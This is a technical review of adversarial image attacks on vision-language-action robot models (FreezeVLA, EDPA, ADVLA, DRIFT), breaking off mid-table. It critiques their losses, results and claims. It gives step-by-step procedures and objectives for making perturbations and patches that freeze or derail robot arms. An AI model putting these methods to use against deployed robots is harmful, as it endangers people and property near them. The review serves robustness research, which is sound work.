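The attack targets an output that stands for doing nothing, and this output differs between models. For SpatialVLA and π0, which predict action chunks, Xin Wang and colleagues used the end-of-sequence token. If the model produces this token first, the chunk contains no movements. For OpenVLA, they used what they call a special "do nothing" token.

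OpenVLA's output format doesn't reserve a token for stopping. A complete stop requires the right value for all six position and rotation tokens and a gripper token that leaves the gripper as it is. Xin Wang and colleagues don't explain which token they mean or how many of the seven had to match.

An attack that targets the bin at 0 won't always stop the arm, because that bin stands for the middle of the range of recorded movements. If the recorded sideways movements ran from −2 to +4 centimetres per step, 0 would stand for +1 centimetre. At six steps a second, the arm would drift sideways by 6 centimetres every second.

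The end-of-sequence token is a strange target for an attack on π0, because the standard version produces movements by flow matching and always outputs a full chunk of actions, so it has no sequence to end early. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) notes that, for the same reason, attacks designed for OpenVLA's tokens can't be applied directly to π0. Xin Wang and colleagues don't name the checkpoint they attacked, and their appendix lists π0 with a continuous action head, which conflicts with the token they targeted.

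The token-based variant, π0-FAST, fits their description better. According to Hugging Face's *π0 fast (PI0Fast)*, the page for a public version of the model, developers train it to predict the next token, as they would a language model. *Best Practice for the FAST Tokenizer*, a technical note, says that FAST has no end-of-sequence token of its own and recommends adding one. It also says that FAST returns a zero action for safety when it can't decode a sequence, so an early end-of-sequence token might stop the arm by triggering this feature. If the target was π0-FAST, which seems likely, the results for "π0" are not evidence about flow matching.

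### Optimising against instructions that resist

An image that freezes the model when the user says "pick up the carrot" may do nothing when the user says "close the drawer". The simplest remedy is to optimise the image for many instructions at once and add up their losses. The cross-entropy loss already gives the most weight to instructions under which the model is still unlikely to freeze. It is 0.01 for an instruction with a 99% probability of freezing and 4.6 for one with a 1% probability. Once the image works for every instruction in the set, the losses are so small that further optimisation changes little, even if the image still fails for other instructions.

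FreezeVLA keeps producing harder instructions. With $P_\theta$ for the probability that the model outputs "freeze", its objective is

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{p'_n \in \mathrm{Syn}(p_n)}\big[-\log P_\theta(\text{freeze} \mid x', p'_n)\big]$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, $\epsilon$ the bound on each pixel value, and $\mathrm{Syn}(p_n)$ the set of versions of instruction $p_n$ with some words replaced by synonyms. The maximum selects the wording that makes freezing least likely. The minimum changes the pixels so that the model freezes even with that wording. The procedure alternates between the two:

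1. For each of 20 instructions, the attacker uses the gradient to find the word with the most influence on the loss.
2. The attacker replaces that word with a synonym from WordNet, a database of English words, and keeps the change if the probability of freezing doesn't rise.
3. After ten such attempts per instruction, the attacker adds up the gradients for all 20 instructions and moves each pixel value by 1/255, staying within the bound.

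The main experiments repeat this 100 times for each image. The paper's update rule adds the gradient, while this objective would require subtracting it, presumably because the paper's loss is the log-probability itself.

The rewordings soon lose their original meaning. In one example, "scale" became "weighing machine" and later "see cable car". This doesn't matter to the attacker, who only needs instructions that the current image doesn't yet work on, but it means that those instructions aren't typical of what users would say.

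The search as described also makes the attack take eleven times as many backward passes. Optimising the pixels takes 2,000 per image, one for each instruction in each round, and the search adds 20,000 attempted word replacements, each with its own backward pass.

### Results at a bound of 4/255

Xin Wang and colleagues took images from LIBERO's validation data and changed each pixel value by at most 4/255. They then gave the model each altered image with the task's original instruction, which they had not used in the optimisation. Their attack success rate is the share of images that put the model into "a consistent paralysis state". The table gives averages over the four suites.

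| Attack | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| One instruction | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| 20 sampled instructions | 49.0% | 92.0% | 25.4% |
| 20 instructions written by o3 | 70.1% | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| 20 sampled instructions, with rewording | 65.1% | 93.2% | 54.2% |
| 20 instructions written by o3, with rewording | 73.3% | 95.4% | 59.8% |

The sampled instructions come from other datasets. For the rest, the researchers showed the image to o3, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it for varied tasks a robot could do there.

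FreezeVLA reports gains of 53 to 78 percentage points over existing attacks, but the comparison is with an image optimised for one instruction. On OpenVLA, most of the improvement comes from optimising the image for several instructions, which alone raises the success rate from 17.0% to 92.0%. Searching for rewordings adds 1.2 points. Nearly all the paper's percentages are consistent with 256 images per suite. If that is the sample size, the search froze the model on 13 more images out of 1,024, which could easily be chance.

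The search matters much more on π0. With the same sampled instructions, the search raises the rate from 25.4% to 54.2% on π0 and from 49.0% to 65.1% on SpatialVLA. With o3's instructions, which are already more varied, it adds only 10.7 points on π0 and 3.2 on SpatialVLA.

Xin Wang and colleagues claim that the rewordings and o3's instructions mostly achieve more together than the sum of their separate gains. In their results, this is true for only one of the three models, OpenVLA, and by less than a point. On π0, o3's instructions alone gain 23.7 points and rewording alone gains 28.8, but the two together gain only 34.4. The combined gain is also smaller than the sum on SpatialVLA. Both techniques seem to help in much the same way, by exposing the image to more kinds of instruction.

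One exception is π0 on the Spatial suite, where o3's instructions made almost no difference (18.8% without them, 18.4% with them) and rewording raised the rate to 46.5%. The Spatial tasks all involve a black bowl and differ only in its location. Perhaps o3's varied household tasks were too different from these to help.

OpenVLA sometimes outputs "freeze" without any optimised attack, and did so on 16.2% of the Spatial images when random noise was added. Some of these may be frames in which the arm would hardly have moved anyway, but Xin Wang and colleagues give no rate for unaltered images. At least 87 percentage points of the 95.4% on OpenVLA come from the optimisation, assuming the noise itself didn't prevent any freezes.

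On SpatialVLA, going from one instruction to 20 raised the success rate from 22.0% to 73.3% with o3's instructions and rewording, and most of that gain came from the first ten. The bound on pixel changes had a larger effect. At 1/255 the attack almost never worked, at 4/255 it worked on most images, and at 8/255 and above its success rate averaged over 95%.

Xin Wang and colleagues take the result at 1/255 as a sign of strong robustness to tiny changes. Their step size in the main experiments was also 1/255, which may partly explain the result, because a single update moves a pixel value to the limit and the optimisation can't make finer adjustments. Running more pixel updates also brought large gains up to about 200, twice as many as in the main experiments, so an attacker could exceed the 73.3% on SpatialVLA.

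### Does a frozen robot stay frozen?

Xin Wang and colleagues argue that an attack that freezes the robot stays effective longer than one that causes wrong movements. When the arm moves the wrong way, the camera's view changes, and a perturbation made for the old view soon stops working. A still robot keeps its viewpoint, so the same perturbation keeps working.

Under ideal conditions, a single image perturbation can freeze a robot controlled by OpenVLA indefinitely. If the model outputs no movement and nothing else in the scene moves, the next picture is the same as the last one. OpenVLA has no memory, so the same perturbation produces the same output again. Only a new instruction could break the cycle, so the perturbation has to work with instructions the attacker hasn't seen.

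In a real scene, someone may reach across the table, or the light may change. Changes are especially likely in the emergencies that worry Xin Wang and colleagues, such as a person intervening. If "freeze" leaves a small drift, the arm's own movement also changes the camera image.

The attacker also has to cause the first freeze, with a perturbation made for one particular picture. If each backward pass took as long as one of OpenVLA's control steps, the full procedure would take about an hour per picture on one consumer graphics card, so the attacker would have to know the picture in advance. The attack might be easiest at the start of a task, when the arm is in a known position, but a real camera never takes exactly the same picture twice.

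Movement is also less of an obstacle to other attacks than the argument suggests. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues optimised a patch on the first frames of a rollout, and it kept working as a real arm moved. Ye and colleagues used a single bounded perturbation for all frames of a task and still redirected the robot in many rollouts. But both teams optimised over many frames, and a perturbation made for a single picture, like those in FreezeVLA, may well stop working when the arm moves.

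Xin Wang and colleagues measured only what the model outputs for recorded images. No robot, simulated or real, carried out the output and sent back a new image. They name the lack of real-world tests as a limitation and describe their evaluation as limited to simulation benchmarks, but it doesn't include simulated rollouts either. The 95.4% is the share of images on which OpenVLA outputs "freeze". It doesn't measure how many robots would stop or for how long. It also can't be compared with the failure rates of other attacks, because a robot that pauses for one step can still finish its task.

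The abstract also goes further than the experiments in describing a single image that reliably paralyses the model across diverse instructions. The evaluation, as described, tests each image on only one new instruction, the original one for its task. This is good evidence that the effect carries over to an unseen instruction, but weaker evidence that one image would work across several.

### Freezing in full rollouts

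The best evidence that an attacker can keep a VLA still during a rollout comes from DURA's natural-looking patches, which made OpenVLA output the attacker's chosen action, apparently no movement, on most steps. The effect can therefore persist as the camera images change. On the real arm, it lasted only while the patch stayed in view, as expected of a model without memory.

Unlike FreezeVLA's images, these patches are optimised over many frames, so they don't depend on a still viewpoint. Their success therefore doesn't confirm the argument that a perturbation keeps working because the robot stays still.

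In its main comparison on OpenVLA, *Hidden in Plain Sight* lists an average of 95.4% for FreezeVLA and 100% for DURA. The FreezeVLA results appear to be copied from those Xin Wang and colleagues published, since all four suite results match to the decimal. If so, the 95.4% is a share of frozen pictures, while the 100% is a share of failed rollouts. *Hidden in Plain Sight* also gives no FreezeVLA result for the setting where the patches come from real-robot recordings.

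VLAs can also stall without an adversarial image. *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026) describes an attacker who places physical obstacles to block the ways the arm could reach an object. The attacker needs to know the arm's geometry but has no access to the model. OpenVLA's success rate was 34.0% with one obstacle and zero with three, while π0.5's was 14.2% with three and zero with five. The robots typically slowed down near an obstacle, drifted into it, and then swung back and forth or got stuck. Where the obstacles leave no way to the object, stopping is the right response, so the failures alone are weak evidence of a fault in the model, but the collisions are stronger evidence.

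## Attacking the vision encoder without touching the action head

Most of the image attacks described so far include the robot's movement in the loss. Embedding disruption leaves it out and instead targets the image vectors, or embeddings, that the projector passes to the language model. OpenVLA's language model receives the picture only as 256 of these embeddings. If a patch changes them enough, the language model receives a wrong description of the scene and will probably produce wrong movements.

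The gradient skips the language model, which saves memory and time, and the attacker doesn't need to know about bins, action chunks or degrees of freedom. But the attacker can't control what goes wrong, because the loss doesn't include a target movement. A large change in the embeddings may also cause only a small error in the movement, if the later layers don't react much to it.

Researchers had already attacked the vision encoders of vision-language models that answer questions or write captions. *PA-Attack* (2026) reports that attacking only the encoder lowered the scores of one such model, LLaVA-1.5, by 77.1% on average, although no pixel value changed by more than 2/255. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes the encoder as the main interface through which adversarial images enter a VLA. Two attacks apply the method to robots, one with a patch and the other with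 a bounded perturbation.

### The two losses of EDPA

Xu and colleagues call their patch attack the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA). It has two losses, and the attacker maximises both. The patch contrastive loss compares the embeddings of the clean picture with those of the same picture with the patch in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{p}'_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{p}'_j)/\tau\big)}$$

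Here $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the clean embedding of square $i$, $\mathbf{p}'_i$ is the embedding of the same square with the patch in view, $N$ is the number of squares, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss is low when each clean square is most similar to the square in the same position in the patched picture.

The loss measures how well each square matches compared with the others, not how much its embedding has changed. The table shows this for one clean square in an imaginary two-square picture, with τ = 0.1.

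| Effect of the patch | Similarity to the same square | Similarity to the other square | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.002 |
| Both similarities fall by 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.002 |
| The other square becomes the better match | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.31 |

In the middle row, the embeddings have changed a great deal, but the loss is the same as in the top row. Pang and colleagues, whose own attack uses a loss of the same form, point out this limitation and add a term that lowers the similarity directly.

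Averaging the loss over the whole picture helps the attacker because a patch can get a high loss only by altering the embeddings of squares it doesn't cover. A patch 50 pixels wide touches between 16 and 25 of OpenVLA's 256 squares, so if it changed only the embeddings of those squares, more than 90% of the terms in the average would stay low. The patch can affect the other squares because the encoder's layers pass information between squares.

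The image-instruction alignment loss involves the words of the instruction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(\mathbf{p}_i,\mathbf{w}_j)-\cos(\mathbf{p}'_i,\mathbf{w}_j)\big|$$

The vectors $\mathbf{w}_j$ represent the $M$ tokens of the instruction. The loss grows when a square's similarity to a word rises or falls. Making an empty corner of the table resemble the word "bowl" raises the loss as much as making the bowl stop resembling it. VLA-Fool's combined attack uses nearly the same formula but also alters the words.

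In OpenVLA, each embedding has 4,096 components, and a ten-token instruction spans at most ten directions in that space. An embedding can therefore turn within the remaining directions without changing the alignment loss. Such a turn does change the contrastive loss if it makes one square easier to confuse with another.

Xu and colleagues print the contrastive formula in the paragraph on the alignment loss and the alignment formula in the paragraph on the contrastive loss. This report matches each formula to its loss using the symbols and the sentence that introduces the combined objective. *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) uses a similar pair of losses, called "feature dispersion" and "image-text misalignment", but compares embeddings of whole pictures instead of single squares.

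The mix-up matters because the two losses don't have equal weight. The full objective is

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} + (1-\alpha_1)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}\big]$$

with $\alpha_1 = 0.8$ in the main experiments. The contrastive loss therefore gets four fifths of the weight, while someone who went by the headings would conclude that the match with the instruction does. Xu and colleagues also divide each loss by its running average, so that the one with the larger numbers doesn't dominate. They optimise a single patch for all frames, in up to 50,000 updates with 16 frames each.

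### Failure rates on three models

Xu and colleagues tested EDPA in LIBERO on OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0. They ran each suite three times with different random seeds, for 1,500 rollouts per suite. The table gives failure rates.

| Model | Condition | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | No patch | 14.1% | 12.0% | 26.9% | 48.1% | 25.3% |
| | Random patch | 34.8% | 39.2% | 37.9% | 74.9% | 46.7% |
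| | EDPA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | No patch | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 4.9% | 2.8% |
| | Random patch | 8.1% | 15.9% | 5.1% | 28.1% | 14.3% |
| | EDPA | 39.7% | 52.3% | 80.8% | 86.4% | 64.8% |
| π0 | No patch | 3.5% | 2.3% | 12.0% | 40.8% | 14.7% |
| | Random patch | 4.0% | 4.3% | 17.5% | 51.9% | 19.4% |
| | EDPA | 29.8% | 39.5% | 44.3% | 70.7% | 46.1% |

Under EDPA, OpenVLA failed all 6,000 rollouts. UADA and UPA each made it fail 97.4% of rollouts in the same experiments, so ignoring the robot's movement did not make the attack on OpenVLA measurably weaker. A later experiment in *RECLAIM* (2026), which presents a defence against patches, supports this result. The undefended OpenVLA succeeded in 3.3% of rollouts under EDPA, compared with about 69% without a patch.

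The optimised pattern also matters for the newer models. Compared with a patch of random noise, EDPA adds about 50 percentage points of failures on OpenVLA-OFT and 27 on π0. On OpenVLA-OFT, the increase ranges from 32 points on the Spatial suite to 76 on Goal. On Long, π0 fails 70.7% of the time with the EDPA patch and 51.9% with random noise, so the pattern accounts for only 19 points.

The three models differ in their cameras, training data and action heads, so we can't tell from these numbers alone why π0 fails least. Its lower failure rate also doesn't establish that it is robust. Tae and Lee (2026) argue in *DRIFT* that its apparent resistance is "largely illusory", because attacks on embeddings ignore the steps by which the model turns noise into a movement.

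For the two newer models, which also use a wrist camera, Xu and colleagues gave each camera its own patch. They note as a limitation that they could not calculate how one patch on the table would appear in both views as the arm moves. In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) object that patches fixed in the camera's coordinates require access to the live camera stream. This is a fair objection for the wrist camera, since a real attacker would need to put something on the gripper or the lens, or alter the picture digitally. It is too strong for a stationary outside camera, because a patch taped to the table stays in the same place in its picture. Xu and colleagues ran no trials on a physical robot, so they have no evidence on how well a printed EDPA patch works.

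### Which loss does the damage

Xu and colleagues also varied the weight $\alpha_1$ from 0 (alignment loss only) to 1 (contrastive loss only). On OpenVLA, the patches were effective at every setting. On OpenVLA-OFT, 0.2 worked best, but the differences were small. On π0, the failure rate rose clearly with $\alpha_1$.

EDPA doesn't need the instruction, because its patches still work without the alignment loss. Xu and colleagues had expected this loss to be unreliable, and they say they added the contrastive loss because some VLAs are poor at relating language to images. This fits the evidence that recent VLAs often rely on the scene rather than the instruction. Disrupting the match between image and instruction does little harm to a model that hardly uses the instruction, but the model must still locate the bowl.

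Pang and colleagues also argue that the vision-language models behind VLAs were not trained on robot scenes, so their image and word embeddings already match poorly there and the alignment loss has little to disrupt. They conclude that EDPA effectively reduces to its contrastive loss on robot data.

The alignment loss alone ($\alpha_1 = 0$) produced effective patches against OpenVLA, which seems to contradict Pang and colleagues. But a patch that changes a square's similarity to the words must also change the square's embedding, so the loss can damage the description of the scene even if the original match meant little. Pang and colleagues were also writing about losses computed on the vision-language model, whereas Xu and colleagues used the encoder of the finished VLA.

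### ADVLA: a new perturbation for every frame

An attack on the embeddings doesn't need a visible patch. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) introduced ADVLA, which changes each pixel by a small bounded amount and computes a new perturbation for every camera picture. They tested it on OpenVLA, with this procedure at each control step:

1. The attacker takes the current picture, computes its embeddings after the projector, and keeps them as a reference.
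2. The attacker adds a little random noise to the picture.
3. The attacker computes the embeddings of the altered picture and the loss, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity to the reference.
4. Each pixel value moves by 1/255 in the direction that raises the loss. Steps 3 and 4 repeat a few times.
5. The model receives the altered picture, and the procedure starts again with the next one.

The noise in step 2 is necessary because without it the altered picture would be identical to the original. Their similarity would then be at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero, so the attacker would have no direction to move in.

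This loss is simpler than EDPA's. It doesn't include the instruction, and it rises or falls with the similarity itself, so it doesn't have the contrastive loss's blind spot. The attack is also easier because an ADVLA perturbation only has to work on the current image, while EDPA's patch has to work on images the attacker has never seen. If the arm moves somewhere unexpected, the attacker computes a new perturbation for the new view.

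Zhang and colleagues tried three versions that use the vision encoder's attention weights. The first multiplies the gradient by the attention at each pixel. The second changes only the roughly 10% of squares with the most attention. The third may change any pixel but computes the loss only on the embeddings of the most-attended squares. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites, with 500 rollouts each.

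| Bound | Iterations | Random noise | ADVLA | Gradient weighted by attention | Only top squares changed | Loss on top squares only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2 | 24.3% | 39.2% | 47.4% | 39.1% | 38.2% |
| 4/255 | 4 | 25.2% | 90.7% | 92.4% | 91.4% | 87.5% |
| 4/255 | 5 | 25.2% | 99.6% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 4/255 | 6 | 25.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| 8/255 | 8 | 23.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

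Random noise of the same size barely raises OpenVLA's failure rate, which is 23.5% of rollouts without any attack. The optimised direction of the changes therefore makes the robot fail. Random noise is a cleaner control than a random patch because it doesn't hide any of the scene.

The failure rate rises from 39% at 2/255 to 91% at 4/255 because of both the larger bound and the additional iterations. Zhang and colleagues set the number of iterations equal to the bound in units of 1/255, so the attack at 2/255 had only two updates. At 4/255, increasing the iterations from four to six raised the failure rate to 100%. More iterations might also raise the failure rate at 2/255 above 39%.

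The bound is also uncertain, because the printed formulas clip each update rather than the sum of all updates. Each update moves a pixel value by 1/255, so clipping it at 4/255 has no effect, and six updates could add up to 6/255 on top of the starting noise. Projected gradient descent normally clips the total, and Zhang and colleagues may have done so in their code. If they didn't, the 100% result reported at 4/255 may come from changes larger than 4/255.

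As described, the attention-weighted version should behave almost exactly like plain ADVLA. The update uses only the sign of the gradient, which doesn't change when the gradient is multiplied by a positive weight. Attention weights are positive, apart from small errors that may arise when software enlarges the attention map to the size of the picture. But the attention-weighted version's failure rate was 8 points higher at 2/255, and it was ahead in all four suites, which is too much for chance over 2,000 rollouts. The code probably does something that the formulas leave out, so the gain is weak evidence that attention weighting helps.

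Changing only the squares that receive the most attention matches the full attack at every setting. It leaves about 90% of the picture alone, so the changes are harder to see. But Zhang and colleagues didn't try the same number of squares chosen at random, so it is unclear whether the attack works because these squares receive the most attention or because any 10% would do.

### Fast for one rollout, slow for a robot in use

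Zhang and colleagues report that one ADVLA iteration takes about 0.06 seconds on an H100 GPU. They needed about 15 hours on the same type of GPU to make one UADA patch for the Spatial suite, and conclude that ADVLA is faster by several orders of magnitude.

The comparison is between a single iteration of ADVLA and the 15 hours of computation needed to make a patch. With six iterations, ADVLA takes 0.36 seconds per picture, or about 80 seconds for a rollout of 220 steps. That is still far less, but a finished patch needs no further computation, while ADVLA must run on every picture. After about 150,000 pictures, or some 680 rollouts of that length, ADVLA has used as much computation as the patch. Its speed is therefore a clear advantage for a researcher who wants to test a model's robustness quickly, and less of one for an attacker who wants to disrupt a robot for weeks.

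On a real arm, the delay would cut the control rate from about six steps per second to two, because six iterations take twice as long as one of OpenVLA's control steps, even on a much more powerful card. An attacker could shorten the delay with fewer iterations or faster hardware. The delay has no effect in LIBERO, because the simulator waits for the next movement.

The bigger obstacle is access to the camera images. Like any bounded perturbation, ADVLA changes the digital image between the camera and the model, and it has to do so live at every step, so the attacker must run software on the robot's computer or control the connection to the camera. Someone with that much control could replace the image with an old one, and might be able to change the movement commands directly. Keeping the changes small is useful mainly if a person or a monitoring program checks the images. For a physical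 robot, this live access is harder to get than the language model's weights, though Zhang and colleagues describe their setting as more realistic because the attacker doesn't need those weights. ADVLA is better evidence of how sensitive OpenVLA is to changes in its embeddings than of what an attacker could do in a warehouse.

### Is the attack "model-agnostic"?

Xu and colleagues call EDPA model-agnostic. They write on their project page that an attacker can use it without prior knowledge of the model's architecture, its action space or the robot arm. Some of these claims hold better than others.

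The claim about the action space is correct, because neither loss includes an action. Xu and colleagues used the same losses on three models: one that outputs action tokens, one that predicts actions by regression, and one that uses flow matching. UADA, by contrast, depends on the values of OpenVLA's action bins.

EDPA's losses don't refer to the robot arm either, so in principle the attack should work on other arms. The experiments don't test this, because they all used the same simulated arm in LIBERO.

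The claim about the architecture is too strong, because the attacker must run the encoder forwards and backwards to compute the gradient, which requires its exact structure and weights. The alignment loss also needs image and word vectors of the same length, so the attacker must have the projector and the table that turns words into vectors. In OpenVLA, that table belongs to the language model. The attacker does not need the rest of the language model or the action head.

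EDPA isn't guaranteed to produce one patch that works on any model, though its name also suggests this. Xu and colleagues made separate patches for each of the three models, using each model's own encoder. They also tested the case where the attacker has only the base model, the general version that developers fine-tuned to produce the model under attack. The table shows average failure rates over the four suites.

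| Model under attack | Random patch | Patch from the base model | Patch from the model's own encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 46.7% | 75.1% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 14.3% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 19.4% | 23.9% | 46.1% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the attack remains significantly effective, but they measure the increase in failure rate against runs without a patch. Measured against a random patch instead, the base model's patch keeps about half of EDPA's effect on OpenVLA, less than a third on OpenVLA-OFT and about a sixth on π0, where it raises the failure rate by only 4.5 points.

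Pang and colleagues computed EDPA's losses on Prismatic, the vision-language model from which OpenVLA's developers started. OpenVLA then failed in 53.8% of rollouts, barely more than the 51.0% with a random patch. Their version of EDPA may be weaker than the original, because they describe the contrastive loss as acting before the projector, while Xu and colleagues define the embeddings after it. With different losses computed on Prismatic, Pang and colleagues raised OpenVLA's failure rate to 66.8%, so the model's weights can still help an attacker.

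Patches sometimes work on a model from another family. When Shaozhen Liu and colleagues reran EDPA with patches made on OpenVLA-OFT, π0 failed in 50.8% of rollouts, against 27.5% with random patches. That is a much larger effect than Xu and colleagues got from π0's own base model, although the two teams used different versions of π0. So an attacker can sometimes do some damage without the victim's encoder, but these tests don't show that this works in general. Lu and colleagues say that most existing patches for VLAs overfit to a single model and fail when the attacker can't access the one under attack.

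An attacker who can download the encoder of OpenVLA or π0 can also download the rest of the model, so for open models, attacking only the encoder saves computation and the work of writing a new loss for each action head. A private model's encoder is normally private too, unless the company built the model on a public encoder and left that encoder unchanged. OpenVLA's developers retrained theirs. Encoder-only access is therefore realistic for some private robots, but none of these studies tested such a case.

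The same limits apply to ADVLA, which needs the weights of the encoder and the projector, and which Zhang and colleagues tested only on OpenVLA. A more exact label is "downstream-agnostic", from the title of *VEAttack* (2025), an earlier attack on vision-language models. It means that the attacker can ignore whatever comes after the encoder.

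## Attacks on continuous action heads

The action heads of OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 output movement values directly instead of action tokens, so an attacker can't apply a loss like UADA's, which needs the probabilities of 256 bins. Some evidence suggests that these models are also more robust in general. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 in LIBERO under 17 kinds of disturbance, including camera noise, motion blur, changed lighting, pushes against the arm and reworded instructions. π0 outperformed OpenVLA by 27.9 points and π0-FAST by 5.1. Since π0-FAST has the same backbone as π0 but outputs tokens, the paper suggests that the continuous action head is an advantage.

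However, none of the 17 disturbances is an image optimised with the model's gradient. A model can tolerate random noise and still fail under a perturbation computed against it. For example, random noise of ADVLA's size hardly affected OpenVLA, but ADVLA made every rollout fail. Experiments with optimised images show that models without action tokens can fail just as completely if the attacker has the weights and uses a loss suited to the action head.

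### From noise to a movement in ten steps

To train a flow-matching model, developers take a recorded action chunk $A$, draw a chunk of random numbers $z$ of the same shape, and mix the two:

$$A_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,A, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The mixture is pure noise at $t=0$ and the recorded chunk at $t=1$. The straight line between them has the constant velocity $A - z$. The network $v_\theta$ learns to predict this velocity from the mixture, the time $t$ and the observation $o$, which consists of the camera images, the instruction and the arm's joint angles:

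$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(A_t, t, o) - (A - z) \big\|^2$$

On the robot there is no recorded chunk to aim for. The model draws fresh noise $A^{(0)}$ and moves it in $K$ small steps along the predicted velocity:

$$A^{(k+1)} = A^{(k)} + \frac{1}{K}\, v_\theta\big(A^{(k)}, \tfrac{k}{K}, o\big), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1$$

π0 uses $K = 10$. Suppose that one value in the chunk starts as −0.50 and the correct movement is +0.30. A perfect network predicts a velocity of 0.80 at every step, so the value moves to −0.42, then −0.34, and reaches +0.30 after the tenth step. The same observation goes into all ten steps, so an altered picture changes the velocity at each of them.

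At the first step, the network receives only noise and the observation, and the noise contains no information about the right movement. The prediction with the lowest training loss is therefore the average movement in the training data for observations like this one, minus the noise. By the last step, the mixture of noise and movement is 90% finished movement, so the network can infer most of the answer without the picture. This is probably one reason the picture matters more in the early steps.

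### Losses without tokens

An attacker can still calculate a gradient, because every step of the update is differentiable. The simplest loss is the squared distance between the final chunk with the altered picture and the final chunk with the clean one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| A^{(K)}_{\text{adv}} - A^{(K)}_{\text{clean}} \big\|^2$$

This loss is computed on the movement the model outputs, rather than on a soft action as in the token version of UADA, but the backward pass has to go through all $K$ steps.

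The alternative is to compare velocities at a chosen set of steps $S$, where $o'$ is the observation with the patch in it:

$$\mathcal{L}_S(\delta) = \mathbb{E} \sum_{k \in S} \Big\| v_\theta\big(A^{(k)}_{\text{adv}}, \tfrac{k}{K}, o'\big) - v_\theta\big(A^{(k)}_{\text{clean}}, \tfrac{k}{K}, o\big) \Big\|^2$$

The attacker maximises either loss. If both runs start from the same noise, their velocities at the first step can differ only because of the picture. In a perfectly trained model, the first-step loss is then the squared distance between the average movements for the patched and clean pictures. A network trained by regression with a squared error predicts the same average, so attacking the first step of flow matching is much like attacking a regression head.

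### When an early error grows

An error that enters at the first step passes through the remaining nine, and each may enlarge or shrink it. Let the error in one movement value be $e$. If the velocity changes by $\lambda e$ when the value changes by $e$, one step turns the error into

$$e + \frac{\lambda}{K}\, e = \Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{K}\Big)\, e$$

With $K = 10$ and $\lambda = 3$, the error grows by 30% per step. An error from the first step ends up $1.3^9 \approx 10.6$ times as large as an equal error from the last step, which has no steps left to pass through. The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

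| Change in the error per step | Final size of a first-step error, relative to an equal last-step error |
|---|---|
| +30% | 10.6 |
| +10% | 2.4 |
| none | 1 |
| −10% | 0.39 |
| −30% | 0.04 |

The calculation assumes that the factor is the same at every step and the picture is clean after the error enters. If the field contracts errors, as in the last two rows, a late error does more damage than an early one.

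The training objective produces contraction when only one movement $A$ is right for an observation. The best velocity is then $(A - A_t)/(1-t)$, which always points at $A$, so the next step corrects for an early error, and in the ideal case the last step removes whatever error remains. Errors can grow when the data contain several good movements for similar pictures. If half the demonstrations go around a cup on the left and half on the right, a small early difference may decide which way the arm goes.

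Tae and Lee added a patch to π0's input image at only one step. The deviation from patching an early step first shrank, then grew about threefold. The immediate deviation was largest when they patched the third or fourth step.

Errors don't necessarily multiply when a model repeats a calculation. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on RD-VLA, which refines its internal reasoning by applying the same layers 12 times. They inferred from the model's overall sensitivity that the error grows by 19% per repetition, which predicts that it would double between 8 and 12 repetitions. The measured error grew by 0.5%. RD-VLA's loop isn't flow matching, but the result shows that a growth rate calculated from the final error alone can be wrong.

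An attack can also succeed without the error growing. Outside this kind of experiment, a patch stays in the picture and adds a new error at each of the ten steps. Even without growth, ten equal errors in the same direction add up to ten times a single error.

### DRIFT's patch on the gripper

Tae and Lee's DRIFT attack maximises the velocity loss at the first step only. They tested it on public versions of π0 and π0.5 fine-tuned for LIBERO. The patch is a 32-pixel square at the bottom centre of the wrist camera's image, over the gripper. It covers about 2% of the image and would be 2 to 3 centimetres wide on a real robot. π0.5 needed a 64-pixel patch, which covers about 8%.

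Placing the patch on the gripper avoids a problem with patches on the table, which change size and angle in the wrist camera's view as the arm moves. The gripper always appears in the same place in that view, so a patch on it should too. Tae and Lee call the patch physically realisable, but they only pasted it into simulated images and didn't test whether a printed one works under changing light.

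They optimised one patch on 696 wrist-camera images from the Spatial suite, using 500 updates on an RTX 3090, and applied it unchanged to all four suites. They ran 100 rollouts per suite and repeated them with three random seeds. Their attack success rate is the drop in the success rate with the patch, divided by the success rate without it. If a model completes 80% of rollouts without the patch and 20% with it, the attack success rate is 75%. This measure doesn't count ordinary failures as attack successes, although a random patch still scores a few points.

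The table gives averages over the four suites, with NAD in brackets. Tae and Lee compute NAD relative to the model's own movement on the clean picture, not a recorded demonstration.

| Patch | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without a patch | 95.0% | 97.3% |
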